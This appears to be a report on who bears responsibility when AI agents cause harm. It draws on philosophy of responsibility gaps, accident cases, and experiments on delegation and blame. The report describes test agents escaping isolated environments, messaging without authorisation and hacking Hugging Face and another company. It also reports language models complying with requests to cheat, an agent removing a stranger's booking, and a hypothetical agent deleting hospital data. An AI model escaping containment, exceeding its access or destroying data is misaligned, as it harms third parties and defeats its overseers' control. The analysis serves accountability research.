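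Suppose the managers at the hypothetical Volkswagen had insisted on a legal solution, and the engineers had tested their AI on thousands of tasks without seeing it cheat. The answer to all three questions about negligence would be no. The managers would still owe the EPA an explanation, and the company might still have to pay a penalty, but it would be hard to say whom to blame. Many philosophers would call this a responsibility gap. Johnson and Verdicchio write that the humans who designed the AI and delegated to it "would be responsible for the AI behavior", but their method only identifies people whose conduct is worth examining.

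In the Hugging Face case, blame depends largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Fortune (2026) reports that security experts think nobody can predict every move of an advanced AI system or every weakness it might exploit. In the same article, Delangue says he is unsure why any leading AI company would not constantly monitor its agents' records, which he calls "101 of agent monitoring". Both views can be right. OpenAI could not have known that its agents would choose Hugging Face, but it could foresee that agents in a hacking test might try to get out, which is why it had built an isolated environment.

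Foreseeability is central to the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and ignored signs that agents had already escaped, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The fact that other companies have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, and it may even count against OpenAI, because a familiar danger is easier to foresee.

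OpenAI's account supports part of the state's case. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging and saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of these findings, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signs should have led it to respond sooner. It is less clear that any individual was to blame, because the people who saw the warning may not have been the people who restarted the tests. The triad treats "top management" and "the engineers" as single parties, so it helps an investigator trace responsibility to OpenAI but gives little help in assigning it to people within the company.

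This may not matter to someone who is suing the company. Tyler Whitmer, who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told Lotz that the group wants legal mechanisms that connect such harms to a responsible human or corporation. Finding a defendant is easier than obtaining accountability, which requires OpenAI to answer questions that someone else has chosen. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI met a subpoena with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

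Accounts differ even on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Stanciuc writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. In the August statement, OpenAI says its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators made the connection the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI's monitoring detected the intrusion, but too late to prevent it.

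Tracing responsibility back also requires a stopping point. The people who invented the training methods OpenAI's researchers used, the investors who funded the work and the people who wrote the training text all contributed in some way. Johnson and Verdicchio's second reason suggests stopping at people who could have made the harm less likely. That would include the staff who decided where to run the monitoring, but not a novelist whose book OpenAI used for training. This rule is sensible, but it does not follow from the three roles of user, designer and artifact.

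### More than three roles

The triad leaves out Volkswagen's drivers. This makes sense for the emissions fraud, because no driver asked the software to cheat. The user of an AI agent, by contrast, gives it a new goal with every task. When Andrew's assistant took a stranger off the gym's waiting list, Andrew was an end user of Claude and OpenClaw, but he was also the commissioning user of the plan the assistant devised.

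Johnson and Verdicchio could deal with this by drawing a separate triad for each artifact, including Claude, OpenClaw and the booking system, but these triads would not form a single chain. Tracing the assistant back through its makers would never lead to the company that left a basic check out of the booking system. To find that company, an investigator has to start from the cancellation and trace each system that made it possible back to its makers.

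One organisation may also supply the model while another runs the test. In August 2026, Meta announced that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. Meta's statement in SHOOTonline's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) refers to a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an independent company it had hired. OpenAI supplied both the model and the test environment in the Hugging Face case, but here two companies were involved, and an inquiry would have to establish what each knew. Irregular may have made the mistake, but Meta knew its own model best and could have told Irregular what to guard against.

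Commercial products can involve more parties, and Axios includes the cloud provider that hosts the model among those who might share responsibility. If a business builds its agent on an open model, which anyone can download and run, the original developer may be unable to monitor the agent or switch it off. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. An inquiry based on the triad can include all these parties as additional commissioning users and designers, but the triad gives no way to compare their shares of responsibility.

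It also lacks a role for whoever supervises an artifact while it runs. Deciding which accounts an agent can use, who approves its actions and who reads its records is neither delegating a goal nor designing an artifact. A well-designed agent can still have a careless supervisor, so "designer" does not cover these tasks well. The original case gave no reason to include such a role, because Volkswagen's defeat device did the same thing on every drive. OpenAI's agents, however, worked for days and changed their plans as they went, and the people who could have stopped them were not watching.

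## Whether responsibility can go missing

An AI agent can harm somebody even when the people who built, deployed and supervised it were all reasonably careful. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, because nobody is to blame for an act that a human would have been blamed for. Others think somebody is nearly always to blame, and that talk of gaps helps companies avoid scrutiny.

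### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary machines. A manual gives the operator control over a machine by explaining what it will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that keep learning. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because it resulted from what the lift had learned in the building.

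Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers whether the machine could be blamed. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody a court could fairly try in the pilot's place.

Their reasoning can be combined into one argument:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
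2. Developers cannot predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. The people who put the machine to work cannot do so either.
4. The machine is not a fitting target for blame.
5. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.
6. For some of this harm, somebody ought to be to blame.

When nobody is responsible for a harm, it may just be an accident. Matthias mentions a technician who steers a Mars rover by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow thinks war is different, because respect for an enemy requires that somebody be answerable for the decision to kill him.

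Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be blamed. He would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the risk passes to whoever sends it into battle. He also compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving their care. A commanding officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and Sparrow agrees that existing weapons fit this model. An aircraft that really chose its own targets would not fit, because the officer's orders would influence its choice but not determine it. Blaming the aircraft would imply that it should be punished, and only something that can suffer can be punished. But a robot that could suffer in the relevant way would deserve the same concern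 as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He concludes that when they kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. This seems wrong. If a commander gave a ten-year-old a rifle, most people would blame him for the deaths that followed, because he knew a child could not be trusted with it.

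The same objection applies to the lift. Its manufacturer could not predict the executive's wait, but it could have programmed the lift to answer every call within five minutes, whatever the lift learned. That would have given the manufacturer control over long waits in general, even though it could not predict this one. Matthias writes in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost optimally, does not rule out errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But people often blame someone who ignored a known risk, even if that person did not know who would get hurt.

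Matthias's explanation for unpredictability, that machines keep learning during use, also fits current AI agents only partly, because the models behind them mostly stop learning when training ends. The agents are still hard to predict when they encounter websites and files that no test included.

### The problem of many hands

A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands. In the latter, according to *The problem of many hands* (Oxford University Press), a group is jointly responsible for an outcome, but it is difficult or impossible to assign responsibility to its individual members.

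Suppose five teams at an AI company each skip one safety check on a new agent, because each assumes the other four checks will be enough. The agent then escapes its test environment. Each team made a small mistake, but none of the mistakes seems bad enough on its own to explain the damage. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, the agent would have escaped even though all five teams carried out their checks properly. Better records would help with the problem of many hands by showing who skipped what and who knew about it, but they would not help with a responsibility gap, because there would be no mistake to find.

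*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) adopts a broader definition of a gap, by the philosophers Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, which makes the boundary between the two problems less clear. On this definition, there is also a gap when people are to blame, but less than the harm seems to call for. The five careless teams might then be a case of both problems. OpenAI's mishandling of early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face is closer to the problem of many hands than to a gap in the strict sense.

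### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm involving computers. Cooper and colleagues examined how machine learning changes each of them.

| Barrier | Nissenbaum's concern in 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many teams and companies contribute to one piece of software | Developers adapt models that other companies trained for general use, and the two may never discuss what the model is suitable for |
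| "Bugs" | Programmers present errors as an inevitable feature of software | Some errors really are inevitable in a statistical system, which makes it easier to excuse the avoidable ones |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the computer that has replaced a human decision-maker | Developers can also blame randomness in training, or point out that the error rate is within its guaranteed limit |
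| Ownership without liability | Companies claim property rights in software while disclaiming liability for it | Companies cite trade secrets to refuse audits, and blame users for misusing unclear products |

Cooper and colleagues illustrate two of these barriers with a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. When it misses a patient's tumour, the developer can say that the system is working as promised, since 6% of its results were expected to be wrong. That may be true, but people decided that 94% was good enough and chose how to train the model. Even the order in which a model receives its training examples can noticeably change how well it detects tumours, so someone could have compared several versions before choosing one.

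What counts as inevitable also depends on how hard people try to prevent it. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers could have dismissed unfair discrimination by AI systems as a bug or as an intrinsic property of machine learning. Many instead developed ways to train fairer models, which made it harder for a company to claim that nothing could be done.

Nissenbaum's barriers mostly hide people who are to blame, so they do not show that no one is to blame. Cooper and colleagues treat tracing harm through a chain of reused models as a technical challenge that people can address. An investigator who finds no one to blame may have found a responsibility gap or may just lack access to the company's records.

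### When the nearest person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators absorb the blame, which protects an automated system's reputation at the expense of people who had only limited control over the system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor was getting too much water, when it was getting too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the substitute reading was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with a filter. Early headlines still attributed the accident to human error, meaning the operators' error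 and not the designers' or managers'.

Elish also discusses a more recent and more difficult case. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had deactivated the car's own collision warning and emergency braking. It had also designed its software not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking towards her phone until about a second before the impact, and began to steer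 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by failing to assess the risks properly, supervise its operators effectively or guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people who monitor a reliable machine to stop paying attention. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

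A Visual Expert article criticises the NTSB for singling out Vasquez after finding so much wrong at Uber. Under the board's rules, its investigations do not assign blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean the person at fault. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he calls the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

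Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019, prosecutors said they did not plan to charge the company. Vasquez was the only party convicted of a crime. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and probably saved Herzberg's life. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected it from some of its operators. She was at fault, but the criminal case left out the people who had made her the car's main protection against a fatal mistake.

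Operators do not take the blame for every accident with an automated system. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several cancer patients massive overdoses while indicating to its technicians that it had not delivered the dose. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more vulnerable to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when it looks as if they could have prevented it.

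Users who have to approve an AI agent's actions can end up in a similar position. Suppose Andrew's assistant had asked him only whether to "proceed with the booking change", and he had clicked yes, as he had fifty times before. He would have authorised the stranger's removal without knowing it. According to an article on AIhub, people in this position also correct many errors before they cause harm, and others then credit the AI with being reliable. This makes the human look even more like the weak point when something finally goes wrong.

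### Humans and machines acting together

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that many supposed responsibility gaps disappear when people stop treating the machine as acting alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe his example of an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and would give orders if necessary. The adult is clearly responsible for what they do together.

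Nyholm applied this idea to two accidents from 2016. In one, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected. If the person in the driver's seat had agreed to supervise the car and take over when necessary, it could make sense to hold that person responsible. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus after its software predicted that the bus would give way. Google monitored its cars' performance and updated them to suit its own preferences, so on Nyholm's account it had the supervisory role and was at least partly responsible. Google accepted some responsibility at the time.

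This reply works well when somebody has effective control over the machine. But it can create moral crumple zones, because a company can call somebody a supervisor without giving them any practical way to supervise. The bank robbery is also an unusually easy case, since the adult wanted the child to rob the bank, whereas OpenAI did not want its agents to break into Hugging Face. To blame the company for the break-in, one has to show that it was careless as well as in charge.

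Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, extend shared responsibility to developers. They argue that developers owe users a duty of care and also have duties to other people an agent might harm. A developer is reckless if it knows about a risk and does not take adequate precautions, and negligent if it does not know but should have found out. They compare recklessness to driving with brakes one knows are faulty, and negligence to never having the brakes checked. Because agents are hard to predict, developers have to test them extensively and tell users what the tests showed.

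This undermines the gap argument's claim that a person must know the relevant facts to be to blame. A developer that could easily have discovered a danger cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. However, Clatterbuck and colleagues say only that people are "at least partly" responsible for what their agents do, and that apparent gaps often close. On their broader definition, partial responsibility can still leave a gap if the harm seems to call for more blame than anyone deserves.

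### Accepting responsibility in advance

Two replies to Sparrow rely on how armies are organised. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* suggests that someone of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command can already settle who is responsible.

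The blank cheque partly answers Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to punish an officer for a machine's decisions, since the officer would have agreed to it. It also guarantees that a victim's family has somebody to confront. But signing it cannot make a general guilty of wrongdoing if they then take every possible precaution. The general can only accept in advance a duty to explain, apologise and make amends. Schulzke's reply depends on an organisation with a clear chain of command, but the model developer, the deployer and the user of an AI agent often belong to different organisations, and none of them can give the others orders.

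### Denying the gap, dividing it or living with it

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including blaming, asking for reasons and correcting behaviour, and thinks people can adapt these practices to include machines. People already do something like this when they read an agent's records to find out why it acted as it did, and then retrain it. But Sparrow asked who deserves to stand trial for killing the soldiers, and retraining the aircraft would not settle that, although it might save other soldiers.

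Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also in 2021, argued that there are four gaps with different causes:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody is to blame for a harm.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot understand or explain to one another what they and the system did.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision from the institution that made it.
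- **Active responsibility gap:** people lack the awareness, ability or motivation to carry out their duties to prevent harm.

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. The division shows that solving one problem may leave the others unsolved. For example, prosecutors found somebody to blame for the crash in Tempe, but convicting Vasquez did not help the next operator stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems that respond to the relevant human reasons, and making sure that at least one person understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. That would close much of the active responsibility gap, but there could still be accidents for which nobody was to blame.

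The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps may be worth having when people face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs or fails somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years whichever patient she chooses. Letting a machine choose might spare her that guilt. The argument applies only when there is no good option. It does not excuse carelessness in building the machine, and somebody still has to answer for the decision to let it choose.

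### An agent that works for days without review

Suppose a hospital gives an AI agent a week to reduce the cost of its data storage. On the fourth day, the agent deletes ten years of research scans that it has mistaken for duplicates. Nobody has checked its work since it started. The developer's tests had shown that the agent destroys valuable data in about one of every 2,000 such jobs, and the developer's customers run 10,000 of these jobs a year. The developer could therefore expect about five such losses a year, though it could not have known that this hospital would lose these scans.

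Matthias would say that the statistic does not settle who is responsible. But it does show that the developer knew about the danger when it released the agent. The developer could have made the agent keep deleted files for 30 days, which would have protected every customer, so it did not need to know which of them would need the precaution. If it left the precaution out to save a little money, it was reckless in Clatterbuck and colleagues' sense. Their reply therefore works even though the developer foresaw only the kind of harm.

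Nyholm's reply needs some adjustment, because nobody was supervising the agent when it deleted the scans. Somebody did decide it could work unsupervised, though, and that person can be at fault. If the developer had recommended a daily review and the hospital had ignored the recommendation, the hospital would share the blame. But if a proper review would have meant checking 40,000 deletions a day, the recommendation would mainly have turned a hospital employee into a moral crumple zone.

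The other replies are less help in assigning blame. A manager who had accepted responsibility in advance would owe the hospital an explanation and an effort to recover the scans. The practices Tigard describes would help the developer correct the agent. Danaher's argument does not apply, since keeping the scans would have wronged nobody.

In a harder version of the case, the developer did keep deleted files for 30 days, published the failure rate and tested the agent thoroughly. The hospital followed all the instructions, and a daily review would not have revealed the problem in time. The agent then emptied the store of deleted files in a way that no test had uncovered. A human employee who knowingly did this would deserve blame, but here nobody does, unless the agent itself is a fitting target. This is a responsibility gap in the strict sense, and none of the replies removes it. However,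 if the developer leaves the weakness in place, it will be to blame when another hospital loses its scans in the same way.

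## How delegation changes conduct and blame

The hospital that lost its research scans had not asked its agent to do anything wrong. Other people might be glad for software to break a rule for them, as long as they do not have to ask outright. Researchers have tested how honestly people behave when they delegate a task to a program, and whom observers blame when software contributes to harm.

### Cheating through a program

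*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with a game in which participants can earn more by lying. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports a number and earns that many US cents. In the first study, 597 people in the United States faced the same ten rolls. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

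The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which each group instructed in a different way.

| How the participant reported | Participants | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 152 | 95% |
| Through a program, by writing down what it should report for each possible roll | 142 | about 75% |
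| Through a program, by choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | 150 | about 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

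Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes rules for the program has to state that a one should be reported as a six, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention a false report. This does not explain the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Those people may have found it easier to write down a lie than to tell it ten times.

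The 15% figure probably overstates how many people meant to cheat. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so a person who set it at random had a 14% chance of counting as honest. Some participants may have chosen a middle position without thinking much. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The stakes were also tiny, since cheating could earn a participant at most 25 cents and only the researchers lost money.

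### Vague goals as an excuse

People are usually to blame only for what they knew or should have known, so a vague instruction is a weaker excuse when they could predict the result. Someone who set the dial to "maximize profit" did not know which rolls the program would change, but could work out that it would have to change some, because there was no honest way to earn more than 35 cents. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do after training on each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. Most participants who chose dishonest examples therefore probably expected the program to lie, even though they could deny having asked it to.

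Volkswagen's managers were in a similar position if, as they said, they set the targets and the engineers came up with the defeat device. People can be responsible for a kind of conduct they made likely, even if they never named it. How far this applies to the user of an AI agent depends on what honest ways the agent had to reach the goal. Andrew's assistant could have kept his place in the queue and waited for a cancellation, so his request to move up the waiting list was not a disguised request to remove someone. If he had told it to get him into a full class within five minutes, he would have had more reason to suspect that someone else would lose a place.

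The experiment also bears on the responsibility of whoever designs the controls. Participants were randomly assigned to use the dial or write rules, and far fewer of those with the dial were honest. A company that offers its customers a setting for "profit" can therefore expect some of them to use it in ways they would not have spelled out as rules. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easy to claim ignorance, and always giving people the option to do the task themselves.

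Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which seems to encourage cheating less than the dial did. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI delegate in the same dice game. They reported asking for some cheating in about 25% of their instructions, a similar share to the group that wrote explicit rules. The study found no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human. A fourth study replaced the dice game with a tax return, in which participants could understate their earnings and so reduce a donation to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human delegates to declare 85.0% of the income and AI delegates 82.9%, a small difference that could still matter across a whole tax system.

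### Whether the delegate obeys

The larger difference was in how often the delegates complied. Köbis and colleagues passed the dice instructions to 975 people and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When an instruction called for cheating on every roll, Llama complied 79% of the time and the other three models 98%. In the tax task, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human delegates complied with only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. Many still refused when given instructions that participants had written for a machine, so the wording does not explain the difference.

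A human delegate might refuse a dishonest request, and shares the blame for carrying it out. A program that nearly always complies provides no such check unless the developer builds one in. Of the warnings researchers tried adding, the most effective was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", placed at the end of the user's request. In the dice game, the three models other than GPT-4 mostly kept cheating after a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, so a developer would have had to foresee each kind of cheating to forbid it.

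All four models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply. The human results should stay relevant longer. If newer models refuse more often, a person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" will have done the same thing but will be less likely to succeed.

### Whom observers blame

Other experiments describe a fictional harm and ask participants how much blame each party deserves. Awad and Levine (2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. One drove and the other was supposed to correct any mistake, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. In the first study, with 786 participants, the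 gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility.

The machine's score also depended on its backup. A machine that failed to swerve scored 68 if the backup was another machine, but 57 if it was a human. In Tempe, likewise, both Uber's software and the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, failed to prevent the collision. A habit of blaming the human would help explain how operators become moral crumple zones.

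But in the last study, a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine. In an earlier study that also presented the crash as a newspaper report, the gap was nearly 11 points among 375 people, so the result may depend on who takes part. A difference of 2.6 points could not explain why Vasquez was the only party convicted.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) separates several meanings of "responsible". It reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with about 200 people. A human or an AI program advised the judge in one experiment and decided the case in the other. Participants saw both humans and AI programs and rated their agreement with statements about each from −3 to 3. They gave humans and AI similar ratings for blame, for causing the outcome and for owing compensation. They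 rated humans at least 0.2 points higher both on having the authority and skill for the task and on having a duty to see it done properly. Participants also thought that an AI making the decision should justify it as much as a human judge should.

People can therefore blame a program for a decision while doubting that the decision was its job. However, blame and compensation received the lowest ratings for both humans and AI. Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser or decision-maker, so their experiments do not show whether blaming the program reduced the blame on its developer or the court that used it.

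Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied situations closer to the way people use AI agents. In their stories, a person and an AI were involved in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately on a scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without blaming another less. The results below come from studies with 50 to 90 participants per story.

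| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to get it by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | about 25 |

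The gap in blame between user and AI was large in the first story, at 0.96 standard deviations, and moderate in the second, at 0.48. This drop can't be attributed only to the AI making more of the decisions, because the second user had also done less wrong, asking only for money where the first asked for a crime. Giving the AI still more independence, in the third story, made almost no difference. The fairest comparison is between the second story and the last, where an AI and a person make the same choice after the same instruction. The person received about 20 points more blame than the AI.

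A further experiment added a developer that had either skipped its security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm in both versions. Including the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Participants were told what the developer had done wrong, which readers of a news report often do not know and may never find out.

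None of these scores shows who deserves blame. Awad and Levine point out that people may blame a machine as they blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes, without thinking anyone should punish the fire. Participants also judge only the facts the researchers give them, in cases where nobody was really hurt. Even if most observers blamed Vasquez, Uber's decision to rely on her would be no more careful. Their opinions still matter, because public pressure and jury verdicts can decide who pays.

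### Whether seeing software as an agent shields its maker

Critics of the word "agent" worry that it draws attention away from the companies behind the software. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like language has this effect. In the main part of the experiment, 718 participants read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such language. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants considered short stories about harm and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility.

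The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views, including those on responsibility. A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, and their opinions did shift, so the method could detect a change. Hou and colleagues caution that one reading session cannot rule out a gradual effect from years of such language. The experiment also tested the effect of what people read, and some may already have thought of AI as an agent.

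Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, compared people's existing beliefs about AI with the blame they assigned. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories where generative AI contributed to an accidental harm, and to divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one story. Those who thought the AI they used every day could plan or feel were barely more likely to do so, and the weak correlations (0.12 and 0.11) could easily have arisen by chance.

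Some jurors reasoned as the critics fear. In one story, an AI system deleted a business's data. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had not checked with anyone first, and put no separate blame on the company that deployed it, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

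These findings are compatible if blame depends on how people see a particular system at the moment of harm, rather than on the general vocabulary of the articles they read. A company would then gain little from calling its product an agent, but might gain more from persuading people that the product acted independently in a given case.

### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen and colleagues then told their jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. One juror had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, this juror gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. The deployer's share fell, even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned and the deployer was the company that had put the AI into use.

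If a deployer should take on all of its AI's fault, then 73% of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI wrongly shifted some of that fault to the victim or the user. But many of those jurors may have just scaled up everyone's share in proportion, and if that is acceptable, the figure drops to 27%. The choice between the two figures depends on whether a deployer should answer for its software as an employer answers for its staff, which no survey can settle.

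Even at the lower figure, declaring that software cannot be at fault risks shifting some of the blame to the person who was harmed, rather than all of it to the company behind the software. A court may then reduce that person's compensation.

### How the people who build AI see their part

Developers can also spread responsibility long before anything goes wrong. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia who worked on systems such as government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Seven each came from universities, the public sector and private companies.

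The interviewees placed much of the responsibility on the lawmakers, employers and clients who set the terms of their work. One said the first question about using data was whether it was legal, and that ethics was too "nebulous" to carry as much weight. Another described their employer as a "highly, highly ethical company" and relied on its values, but could not remember what its motto stood for. The interviewees also placed responsibility on machines that might change in ways nobody had foreseen, and on users, with one comparing the work to making a gun for a soldier.

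The developers interviewed accepted some of the responsibility because only they understood the technical choices. A client, one said, is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". Like the program with the dial, developers are given a goal and left to choose how to meet it. One interviewee described executives who told data scientists to maximise profit, did not understand the resulting models, and then discovered that the company's advertisements were supporting a neo-Nazi website. Nobody had asked for this, and the executives could say they had only set a target, while the data scientists could say they had only met it.

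In interviews, 26 people from AI research, law and policy said that the work of designing, developing, deploying and regulating a system is spread across many parties, which makes it hard to design for accountability. They also worried about users who lack the technical knowledge to challenge a system that affects their lives. They thought accountability depended partly on building systems that people can question and correct while using them.

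Modular software makes it easier to pass responsibility on. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”*. Engineers usually build a product from modules that other people wrote, then pass it on to others who adapt it further. Many of the interviewees did not think it was within their power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions about possible harms in ethical guidelines. They tended to leave such work to low-status staff, or to assume that it belonged to the previous or next person in the chain. Ruster's 2025 literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, likewise lists modular software and the supply-chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible practice.

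The interviews record what people said about responsibility, not what they did, and they took place before companies widely sold AI agents. But modern agents are modular too. The people who trained the model behind Andrew's assistant could have expected the agent software to ask before cancelling a booking. That software's programmers could have expected any booking site to refuse such a request, and the site's programmers could have expected only human customers. Each assumption would have been reasonable if one of the others had been correct.

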